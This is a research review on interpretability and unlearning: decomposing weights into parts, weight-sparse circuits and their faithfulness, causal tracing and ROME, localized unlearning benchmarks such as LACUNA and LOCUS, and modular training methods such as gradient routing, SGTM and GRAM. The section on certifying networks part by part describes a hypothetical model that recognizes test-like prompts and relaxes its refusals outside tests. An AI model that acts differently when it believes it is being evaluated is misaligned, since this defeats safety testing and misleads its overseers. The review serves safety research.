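If the pieces are real parts, an engineer should be able to change one and predict what happens. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces in one MLP matrix that were active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)", and hardly anywhere else. They changed one piece's output direction to favor the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as the surprised face ":o". The model did so, with some side effects on other text.

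Bushnaq and colleagues compared the manual edit with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that learns a small addition to a weight matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed nearby tokens less than the manual edit did but disturbed the rest of the data more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. The researchers say that they picked a favorable case, and that the edit is most promising where labeled examples are scarce.

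The experiment is some evidence that a piece can be found and replaced, since later layers used the new output. It doesn't test completeness. Overwriting one piece is enough to add an "o", but deleting that piece might not stop the model from completing emoticons, because five similar ones remain.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) came closer to testing a removal. It applied an earlier version of the method, without the adversary, to GPT-2 small on two sentences about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. Suppressing one or two rank-one pieces in the first MLP block (two for Bryant, one for each of his names) made the model much less likely to name the right sport and hardly affected its answer for the other athlete. But the removal was incomplete, because the model could still retrieve the fact in the other direction, from sport to athlete.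 When asked for the most famous athlete in golf, the edited model still answered "Tiger Woods".

### Training with most weights at zero

Developers can train a network with few connections instead of trying to separate the parts of an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Because each neuron has so few connections, a concept can't easily be spread over many neurons.

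They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task they trained a mask to select a circuit of neurons and channels (single coordinates of what a head or block reads or writes), and froze everything outside the circuit at its average value. At the same accuracy, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the intact sparse model badly hurt performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

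One circuit with only nine connections determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron in the first MLP block responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues tested this on the full model, and it failed as predicted, as did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a small circuit alone, because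 the explanation predicted a mistake on inputs that nobody had used to find the circuit.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed total size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Adding more zero weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives smaller circuits and better predictions. But Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never match frontier models. On harder tasks, they also still found concepts spread across several neurons that had other functions too.

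Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined such models without choosing a task first. They deleted one weight at a time, found the tokens where predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and computed

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{L_{\text{rule}}-L_0}{L_{\text{deleted}}-L_0}$$

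where $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_{\text{deleted}}$ the loss without the weight, and $L_{\text{rule}}$ the loss with the weight partly restored. If deleting a weight raises the loss by 10 units and restoring it under the rule leaves only 2 of them, recovery is 80%. A rule passed if recovery was at least 75%, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule covered no more than half of all tokens.

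On fresh text, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in another sparse model reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights in even the better model had no reliable rule. The rules can only refer to nearby tokens, so the test may miss some weights that have a clear role. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, but an auditor would need to know what the weight does.

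### Whether the small circuits are the model's own

The main criticism of this work is that the search for a circuit can create an ability the model never had, as it can with masks on untrained networks. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on children's stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then looked for a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when", and the same sentence about a boy with "is". A circuit of about 30 neurons and channels got this right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 for choosing the correct pronoun, which the model does do.

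Some neurons also changed roles. One was active on male names in the full model, but in the extracted circuit it was active on female names, with the opposite sign.

In another test, the circuit had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and the two names had opposite genders in every training example. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target accuracy. Many of these found only this rule, which always fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it can't have been using that rule.

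Drori concludes that the flaw is in the extraction method, not in sparse training. His results also don't apply directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because he set the excluded parts to zero and they used averages. Zeroing gave him smaller circuits, but he suspects that averages would have been more faithful, while adding around 100 neurons and channels to the circuit for the pronoun task. Someone who replied to his post reported that averages gave smaller circuits. Another person, who works on parameter decomposition, replied that the same problem occurs there. With enough parts to choose from, a search can remove important ones whose effects happen to cancel. They suggested having an adversary decide which of the excluded parts to switch back on.

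### Certifying a network part by part

The safety plan that depends most on this research is to certify a network by explaining each part, checking that the part is harmless, and combining the explanations. The plan deletes nothing, so it doesn't matter whether deletions last. But the auditor has to account for every part, and the parts must interact weakly enough that the separate explanations still hold when the whole network runs.

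If a network has 100 parts and any two might interact, there are

$$\frac{100\times 99}{2}=4{,}950$$

pairs to check, and 161,700 groups of three. If each part interacts with only three others, there are 150 pairs. The 9,972 pieces in Bushnaq and colleagues' small model form almost 50 million pairs.

Individually small interactions can also add up. Suppose each of the 100 parts contributes 1 to some score and each of the 4,950 pairs contributes another 0.01. An auditor who ignores the pairs predicts 100, but the true total is 149.5. If the signs of the interactions were random, the error would usually be below 1, so an audit might look accurate on ordinary inputs and fail on an input that gave the interactions the same sign.

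The danger may come entirely from how the parts interact. One part might recognize that a prompt looks like a test, and another might refuse dangerous requests. Both look harmless, and the second looks desirable. But if a connection between them weakens refusals whenever the prompt doesn't look like a test, the model could pass safety tests and still comply with dangerous requests in real use.

Bushnaq and colleagues designed their strict removal test partly so that explanations could add up. If the pieces in a set $S_1$ explain the output on input $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ explain it on $x_2$, then switching on both sets should leave both outputs roughly as they were:

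$$f(x_1\mid S_1)\approx f(x_1\mid S_1\cup S_2),\qquad f(x_2\mid S_2)\approx f(x_2\mid S_1\cup S_2)$$

They say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this. Their circuits also record how strongly one piece influences another, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from the explanation alone.

An auditor who reads interactions from the weights will also find misleading ones. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) multiplied out the matrices of a one-layer transformer to get the direct connection between every pair of tokens and features. The strongest connection from the token "IN" favored "utions" as the next token, which never follows "IN" in the training data. Such connections are a side effect of superposition, and most do nothing on ordinary text. Removing the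 least effective 70% barely changed the loss. But nearly half of the 331 million connections seemed to help the model at least slightly, which is still far too many to read. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between the pieces in a parameter decomposition.

Weight-sparse models mostly avoid this because the unwanted connections don't exist, which Gao, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes as their big advantage. Even in these models, the components of a small circuit can have many connections outside it. The components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The bracket circuit can be drawn with four connections, but its channels have 283. An auditor would have to explain the remaining connections too, since they could matter on inputs outside the task.

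These are also very simple behaviors. Commenting on Gao's announcement, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons and channels.

Gao and colleagues propose a narrower audit. Developers would train a sparse model alongside a dense one, only on a subject such as deception or refusal, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal from double to single and passed the change across the bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar edit on another task worked less well. Such an audit could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, but only for inputs like those in the narrow training set.

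## Deleting knowledge where it is stored

A developer may want a trained model to lose specific knowledge, such as how to culture a pathogen or where a private citizen lives. Retraining without the relevant data would work, but it costs too much to repeat for every request. Machine unlearning changes the existing model instead. The developer supplies a forget set, which contains examples of the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which contains examples of knowledge to keep. The usual methods then fine-tune the model to do badly on the forget set and normally on the retain set.

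Fine-tuning every weight this way tends to damage unrelated abilities. Localized unlearning tries to avoid the damage by finding the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge and changing only those:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\big(m\odot\nabla L_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta)\big)$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for weights that may change and 0 for the rest. Tian, Liang and colleagues argued for this plan in *To Forget or Not?* (2024) and credited localization with protecting the knowledge their models were supposed to keep.

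The plan needs a store that is findable, selective, complete and durable. Correcting a fact instead of deleting it also requires the store to be replaceable.

### Causal tracing and the edits built on it

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known method for locating a fact, causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The first run is normal, and the program records all the activity. Say the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.90. The second run adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so the model can't tell what the subject is, and the probability falls to 0.10. The third run keeps the noise but restores the recorded activity at one layer and one token. The score for that place is

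$$\text{effect}=P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\text{noised}}(\text{Seattle})$$

If restoring one MLP block's output raises the probability of the answer from 0.10 to 0.50, the block's effect is 0.40. Tracing tests whether a piece of activity is enough to bring the answer back, whereas ablation tests whether the model needs it. On average, the MLP blocks with the largest effects were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

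The researchers then built an editing method, ROME, on this result. It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP block, $W$, as a lookup table. The neurons' activations for "Space Needle" form the key, $k$, and $Wk$ is what the block writes to the residual stream. To make the model answer "Paris", ROME first searches for an output $v^*$ that would produce that answer, then changes the matrix to

$$W'=W+\frac{(v^*-Wk)\,c^\top}{c^\top k}$$

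The edit adds a rank-one matrix to the original weights, and multiplying the resulting $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$. For any other key $k'$, the output changes in proportion to $c^\top k'$, and ROME uses a $c$ that keeps this change small on ordinary text. The edits also worked on rephrased prompts and mostly left facts about other subjects unchanged, which looked like good evidence that tracing had found where the fact was stored.

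However, tracing locates a fact less precisely than an edit to a single layer suggests. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that its version of tracing restores ten layers at a time, and that a fact seems to be spread over several consecutive MLP blocks.

### Finding a fact doesn't tell you where to edit it

Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that tracing a fact in a model gave no insight into which MLP layer was best to edit. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there, so they edited facts at different layers and compared the results with those from tracing. They could also override a fact by changing weights well away from the place that tracing had identified.

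An edit at one layer can override a fact stored in another. Suppose layer 6 contributes 3 points of evidence for "Seattle". An edit at layer 12 that subtracts 3 points from "Seattle" and adds 3 to "Paris" changes the answer without touching layer 6. That may be enough to correct a mistake, but it doesn't delete the knowledge, because anything that later disturbs layer 12 could bring "Seattle" back.

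Perhaps causal tracing is just a poor way to find facts, and a better method would find the right place to edit. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ruled out that explanation in their experiments by planting the facts themselves. They wrote the output of an MLP block as

$$M=\sum_i m_i v_i$$

where $m_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$, its value vector, is what the neuron writes to the residual stream. They took 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors and first trained a model on 90% of them, the retain set. They then chose 10% of the value vectors at random, froze everything else, and trained the model on the remaining questions. Whatever the model learned in that second stage had to enter through the chosen vectors.

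The researchers then tried to remove the knowledge. In the "Oracle" condition, the unlearning program could change only the vectors that had learned the forget set. In the "Random" condition, it could change only a different 10% of the vectors, none of which had learned it. The researchers made 16 comparisons, covering four unlearning methods, two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and two measures of the trade-off between forgetting and retention. Oracle did better in nine and Random in seven, but no difference was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3).

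With five runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a small advantage, but a developer who locates knowledge before deleting it presumably expects a large one. Lee and colleagues also tried training the edited model to match, layer by layer, the MLP outputs of the model that had never seen the forget set. The match was about as close when they changed the wrong vectors as when they changed the right ones.

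Three existing localization methods did no better than random selection on the same data. On a scale where higher means a better trade-off, randomly selected vectors scored 0.529 in the Llama model, and the vectors selected by the three methods scored 0.491 to 0.525. In the OLMo model, randomly selected vectors scored 0.582, and the best of the three methods scored 0.542.

*Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also tested planted facts and found that locating a fact did not reliably show where to edit it. The paper's localization method scored 0.981 at identifying the storage site, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the storage site was the better place to unlearn for only 17 of 36 facts. Training a small LoRA addition gave the better result for 35 of the 36. The best place to edit also depended on the unlearning method. When Qian and colleagues chose the most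 promising weights separately for two closely related methods, the overlap between the two selections was only about 0.14.

### Testing whether the knowledge comes back

These comparisons mostly judge a model by how it performs right after the edit, so they can't distinguish deletion from suppression. A relearning test can. The experimenter fine-tunes the edited model, asks about the removed knowledge again, and computes

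$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{a_{\text{after}}-a_{\text{edited}}}{a_{\text{original}}-a_{\text{edited}}}$$

where each $a$ is the accuracy on the removed knowledge. If accuracy fell from 80% to 30% and fine-tuning brings it back to 70%, the model has recovered 80% of what it lost.

If the fine-tuning data contains the deleted answers, the edited model has to be compared with one that never knew them, because it could be learning them from the data. A cleaner test uses data without the answers. If a model recites Alice's phone number after training only on other people's numbers, her number must have survived in its weights. If it doesn't recite her number, that is weaker evidence that the number was deleted, since a different test might have recovered it.

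### LACUNA, a test with a known answer

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, combined planted knowledge with a relearning test. They further trained two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights (those outside the last two layers and a few other parts), with no overlap. Text about a person could change only their group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weight. They then used three groups as the forget set and the other three as the retain set.

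Because Boglioni and colleagues knew where the details had gone in, they could check whether unlearning changed those weights. They gave every weight a score $s$, based for instance on how far unlearning moved it or how directly it reversed the change from planting, and computed

$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(s_i>s_j)$$

where $i$ is a random weight from the forget groups and $j$ a random weight from elsewhere. An AUC of 1 means that the method hit exactly the right weights, and 0.5 means that it did no better than chance. They tried several scoring formulas and reported the most favorable one for each method.

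They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, edits the early and middle MLP layers. MemFlex is the localization method from *To Forget or Not?*. SimNPO doesn't localize at all and simply fine-tunes the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. For comparison, they built OracleGrad, which uses a very simple unlearning objective but may change only the weights of the forget groups. These are the results for email addresses:

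| Method | AUC (1B) | Forget-set tokens still correct (1B) | Retain-set tokens correct (1B) | Change in MMLU (1B) | Change in MMLU (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 | −1.5 |

SimNPO unlearned most of the email addresses, but it changed the weights that held them hardly more than other weights. Its AUC of 0.515 means that a weight from the forget groups changed more than a weight outside them 51.5% of the time. In the larger model, SimNPO also lowered the general knowledge score by almost 29 points, a loss that OracleGrad avoided. OracleGrad could change only the weights in the forget groups, which guaranteed its high AUC, so its forgetting and retention are more informative.

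For the relearning test, they fine-tuned each edited model on details of people outside both the forget set and the retain set. They then asked about each of 100 forgotten people 200 times and counted a leak if the right answer appeared even once. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked large parts of the forget set. SimNPO leaked fewer email addresses, and OracleGrad leaked the fewest. But for phone and driver's license numbers, SimNPO resisted relearning as well as OracleGrad did, despite missing the right weights. Targeting the right weights therefore seems to help deletion last, but it isn't always necessary.

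This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found no benefit from knowing the right location. Part of the explanation may be that they measured forgetting and retention straight after unlearning, whereas much of OracleGrad's advantage appeared under later fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues also changed only the location, running the same unlearning method on the right weights and on an equally large set of wrong ones. OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its objective and in the number and location of the weights it may change. Running OracleGrad on a random set of weights of the same size, followed by the relearning test, would show how much the location contributes.

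### Why planted knowledge may be easier to remove

In all these experiments, the researchers could find the knowledge because they had controlled where in the network it could be stored. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Boglioni and colleagues found that models memorized fewer personal details when only 5% of the weights could change. At 1% or 2%, the models memorized too few to be usable. Without that limit, training would probably have used more of the network.

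The planted facts also have few connections to anything else. No other knowledge depends on an invented person's license number, but knowledge of how a pathogen spreads overlaps with epidemiology, and a model may have learned it many times from different sources. In LACUNA, the knowledge to keep was also of a different kind from the knowledge to forget. If the forget set held email addresses, the retain set held some other kind of detail. The researchers did this because some methods did badly when both sets held the same kind. A real request would more often be to forget one person's address and keep everyone else's.

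OracleGrad is therefore close to a best case. Boglioni and colleagues warn that memories may not be very localized in ordinary models, and suggest that developers with sensitive data confine it to chosen weights during training.

### Editing where the model looks facts up

The best case for localization in ordinary models comes from studying what a component does, as well as how much it affects the answer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) distinguishes two stages in recalling a fact. In the first, called fact lookup, the model reads an athlete's name and certain MLP layers add information such as the athlete's sport to the residual stream. In the second, later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Methods like causal tracing select components by their effect on the output, so they may favor the extraction stage, which many facts share. An edit there can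 stop the model from answering one kind of question but leave the sport in the residual stream, where a differently worded question could still retrieve it.

To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activity at each layer of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The classifiers' accuracy rose sharply at some layers, which suggested that the MLP blocks there were supplying the sport. They then fine-tuned only those blocks so that the models would name the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they edited the same number of weights chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching or at random, and also fine-tuned the whole model.

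They asked about the sports again in multiple-choice form. They also ran a relearning test, retraining each model on half of the edited facts and testing it on the other half. Edits to the lookup layers held up best on both tests. The original answers were harder to recover with multiple-choice questions, and the facts left out of retraining came back slowly or not at all. Edits guided by effects on the output often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model, and sometimes did worse.

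The model learned these facts in ordinary training, so the result doesn't depend on the facts having been planted. The result is also compatible with what Lee and colleagues found. Both of their regions were random samples of value vectors from the entire model, so each contained about a tenth of every layer, including the lookup layers. It may matter which layers an edit changes but not which neurons within those layers.

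The method is harder to apply to dangerous knowledge. A classifier can find the lookup layers for athletes because there are only three sports to predict. For more varied facts, Guo and colleagues had to trace paths backward from the extraction components instead. A hazardous skill that combines many facts and steps may have no single lookup stage.

### LOCUS and hazardous knowledge

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, applied localization to the hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions of WMDP. Their method, LOCUS, pairs each hazardous question $x_h$ with a harmless one $x_b$ on the same topic. For each part of the model it computes

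$$C=\big[s(x_h)-s(x_h;\,b)\big]+\big[s(x_b;\,h)-s(x_b)\big]$$

where $s$ is the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong ones, and $b$ and $h$ mean that the part's activity comes from the harmless or the hazardous question. The first bracket is large if the model needs the part's hazardous activity to answer. The second is large if that activity also strengthens the answer when the rest of the model is reading the harmless question.

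LOCUS selects the highest-scoring 20% of layers, then of blocks within them, then of weight matrices within those. It finds the directions in which activity differs most between the paired questions, removes any overlap with directions important for ordinary text, and weakens the matrices' response to what remains. Finally, it fine-tunes the most relevant 1% of weights in those matrices, trying to avoid changes that would affect other abilities. LOCUS changes more than this 1%, since the weakening step can alter every weight in a matrix.

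In Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 62.1% to 38.9% (guessing would give 25%). The model kept 95.8% of its general ability, averaged over five benchmarks. Removing only biology knowledge lowered the biology score by 27 points and the other two subjects' scores by less than 1 point each. That is a much cleaner separation than Bair and colleagues got by ablating attention heads, but only between broad subjects. The general benchmarks wouldn't detect a loss of harmless biology knowledge closely related to the target.

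The location of the edits seems to have contributed to this result. Editing a few matrices chosen by LOCUS lowered accuracy more than editing random sets of the same size, though the advantage shrank with larger sets. The knowledge was still spread out, since the top 20% of matrices accounted for only 47% to 58% of the total effect in the three models tested.

Das and Roy then fine-tuned the edited models on a small number of held-out biology questions. The last column shows the share recovered, calculated from their figures for Qwen3-8B, which scored 64.8% on biology before unlearning.

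| Method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after fine-tuning | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on all weights | 38.9% | 64.5% | 99% |
| Gradient ascent plus retain set | 40.7% | 64.1% | 97% |
| Changing internal representations | 42.3% | 63.8% | 96% |
| LOCUS | 37.8% | 58.4% | 76% |

LOCUS slowed recovery considerably, but the model still regained about three quarters of what it had lost. The LOCUS paper therefore describes the result as greater resistance to recovery, not permanent deletion. The fine-tuning data came from the target subject, so some of the gain could be new learning.

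Das and Roy report that gradient ascent on all weights kept 87.4% of general ability, but applying their formula to their benchmark scores gives about 79%. The corrected figure would make LOCUS's advantage even larger, but the discrepancy is a reason for some caution about the size of that advantage, and the comparison needs independent replication.

### If the knowledge is spread out

When many weights each contribute a little to a dangerous answer, a light edit leaves much of the knowledge behind, and a heavy one damages other abilities. Han and colleagues found the same trade-off in their ablations, and the LOCUS experiments roughly measure it for hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning 0.1% of the selected weights in Qwen3-8B left accuracy on the hazardous questions at 53.7%. At 1%, accuracy was 41.2% and the model kept 96.1% of its general ability. At 5%, accuracy was only a little lower, at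 38.8%, but the model kept only 91.8% of its general ability.

The lighter edit will probably suppress the knowledge without deleting it. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for value vectors that carried recognizable concepts and checked how unlearning changed them. Existing methods barely altered these vectors and mostly kept the model from using them. Ablating the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to extract, so more thorough deletion is possible when a concept has its own vector.

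Suppressed knowledge can return even when nobody is trying to recover it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) cites work by Doshi and Stickland in which ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated data restored knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. It attributes this to unlearning methods changing weights that general abilities also use. Some newer methods prepare a model to resist such fine-tuning, but the knowledge remains in its weights. Suppression can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private and controls who fine-tunes the model, but it offers much less protection once the weights are public.

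The heavier edit damages related knowledge. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026), Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt tested whether entanglement is the cause. They trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia text but used gradient routing for different fractions of the training, so biology was more separate from other subjects in some models than in others. They then removed biology from all six with three unlearning methods. For the same amount of forgetting, the ordinary model lost about four times as much on other subjects as the most separated models under two of the methods. Under the third it lost 1.3 times as much, a difference within the margin of error.

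Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the training method could have changed the models in other ways. But the experiment is good evidence that a model's internal organization affects how selectively developers can remove knowledge from it. Unlearning did more damage to the models' knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects closest to biology, than to their knowledge of distant ones. The unlearning methods had no examples from those subjects to protect, and a developer who removes dangerous biology has the same problem with any neighboring subject left out of the retain set.

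## Training networks to be modular

Developers can choose a removable part of a network in advance and train the network to store its knowledge of a subject there, instead of looking for such a part after training. LACUNA did this to build a test with a known answer, and others do it to make useful models from which they can later delete a subject. Golechha and colleagues' clusterability penalty separated a network's wiring without separating its functions, but it treated all training data alike. The methods that work better treat text differently according to its subject.

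### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling which parts of a network learn from which data. For each training example, the experimenter supplies a mask $m$ over the neurons of a layer, and the program replaces the layer's activations $h$ with

$$\tilde h=m\odot h+(1-m)\odot\mathrm{sg}(h)$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}(h)$ equals $h$, but the program treats it as a constant when it computes gradients. The two terms add up to $h$, so the mask doesn't change the network's prediction, but the gradient passes only through neurons whose mask is 1. To put virology in 80 neurons, the experimenter sets the mask to 1 for those neurons and 0 for the others on text about viruses, and to 1 for all neurons on other text.

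Cloud and colleagues tried a similar method in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers, and deleted those neurons after training. The deletion raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so at first it wasn't selective. They then repaired the model with 32 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary text, and briefly trained it on two hazardous texts to test whether it would relearn the hazardous material. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. This is evidence of some separation, though relearning from only two texts is a weak test.

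### Selective gradient masking

Blocking the gradient at a neuron to protect it from virology text doesn't stop that text from changing the neuron's outgoing weights. The gradient for an outgoing weight $v$ is the neuron's activation $h$ times the gradient at the product $hv$, so the program can compute it without going back through the neuron. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) fixes this with selective gradient masking (SGTM), which computes every gradient normally and then sets those of the protected weights to zero.

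SGTM reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the forget set. If the subject to remove is biology, training works like this:

| Training text | Weights used to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Unlabeled | All | All |
| Labeled as something else | All except the reserved weights, which are set to 0 | All except the reserved weights |

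After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The training described in the last row of the table prepares the model for this, because it makes the rest of the network predict ordinary text without those weights.

Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. They compared it with two data filters. The weak filter left out articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labeled as biology, and the strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. At any given level of general knowledge, the SGTM model was worse at predicting biology than either filtered model, probably because some biology remains in articles with other labels and the SGTM model learned less of it. The SGTM model also kept more knowledge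 of the neighboring subjects than the strictly filtered model did.

SGTM slowed training, requiring about 6% more computation to reach the same loss on general text (Shilov and colleagues also give a figure of 5%). This increase is small compared with the extra computation that weight-sparse transformers need.

The relearning test measured how much biology text each model needed, when fine-tuned on an even mix of biology and other text, to predict biology as well as an ordinary model. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's internal activity on the forget set, needed only 13 million biology tokens. The SGTM model needed 92 million, compared with 85 million for the weak filter and 92 million for the strict one. The original training set contained about 137 million biology tokens, so the SGTM model was close to learning the subject from scratch.

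The SGTM model was slightly worse in general, which could have slowed its relearning. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training was stopped early, so that both were equally good at other subjects. The two relearned at about the same rate in the later stages, so SGTM seems about as durable as filtering, but not clearly more so. The models were too small to get meaningful scores on tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP, so all of these results measure how well the models predict text.

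### One model with several removable modules

A company might want to give virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else. Filtering would require a separate training run for each version of the model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, get several versions from one run with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). They add a small module for each sensitive subject beside the ordinary MLP block in every layer, so that the layer computes

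$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the ordinary block, or core, and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules. The core is always on ($m_1=1$), and each of the other $m_i$ is 1 or 0 depending on whether that module is on.

Three settings govern training. On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from this text, but the rest of the network learns from it only with probability $p_{\text{as}}$. On general text, the core always learns, and with probability $p_{\text{cr}}$ the program also switches on one module at random, so that the core learns to work both with and without modules. The third setting, $p_{\text{af}}$, determines how often each sensitive subject appears in training.

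Roland and colleagues report most results as a compute ratio, which measures how far through its own training an ordinary model was when it reached the same loss:

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{L^{-1}(\ell)}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss of the model under test, $\ell_{\text{baseline}}$ is the final loss of the ordinary model, and $L^{-1}$ gives the training step at which the ordinary model reached a given loss. For example, if the ordinary model trained for 100,000 steps and reached a virology loss of 2.5 at step 60,000, any model with a virology loss of 2.5 has a compute ratio of 0.6. A ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean the model has learned 60% of virology, because much of the early progress on any subject is learning ordinary English. Even a model trained on no virology papers scores well above zero.

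The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The training data was 16 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialized code. Roland and colleagues compared one GRAM model, trained on all the data, with five filtered models, one trained on only the general data and the others on the general data plus one of the four subjects. With the matching modules on or off, the GRAM model did about as well as each filtered model on the material that model was trained to handle, and about as badly on the subjects left out of its training. Training the GRAM model took a fifth of the computation needed to train all five filtered models.

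They then fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. This undid most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training, but much less of the effect of GRAM or filtering. The GRAM result is a little surprising because the shared weights learned from half of the sensitive batches in this experiment ($p_{\text{as}} = 0.5$).

A simpler method did as well as GRAM here. Roland and colleagues trained a model on only the general data, froze it, and trained a separate LoRA addition for each sensitive subject. They note that the small amount of sensitive data favored LoRA. The two methods differed more when several subjects were switched on at once. GRAM's virology score stayed the same with all four modules active, while combining the LoRA additions worsened performance in every category. Because GRAM's four modules can be combined freely, one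 training run gives 16 versions of the model, which would take 16 runs with filtering.

Both methods stayed close to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell, both before and after fine-tuning. The ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size, and Roland and colleagues note in their announcement of GRAM that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. One less encouraging explanation for the fall after fine-tuning is that the attacker's data stayed at half a million tokens per subject while the training data grew with the model. By a rough calculation, that was about 20% of the smallest model's training data on a subject and 0.2% of the largest model's. The two largest sizes also had only one run each, and at 5 billion parameters GRAM's score on the subject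 it kept did not fit the trend.

Roland and colleagues announced GRAM on July 8, 2026. Anthropic, which collaborated on it, had not yet applied it to its production models. Roland and colleagues also had not yet tested what happens when developers turn such a model into an assistant. That step trains all the weights further, which could weaken the separation.

### Why unlabeled text tends to end up in the right place

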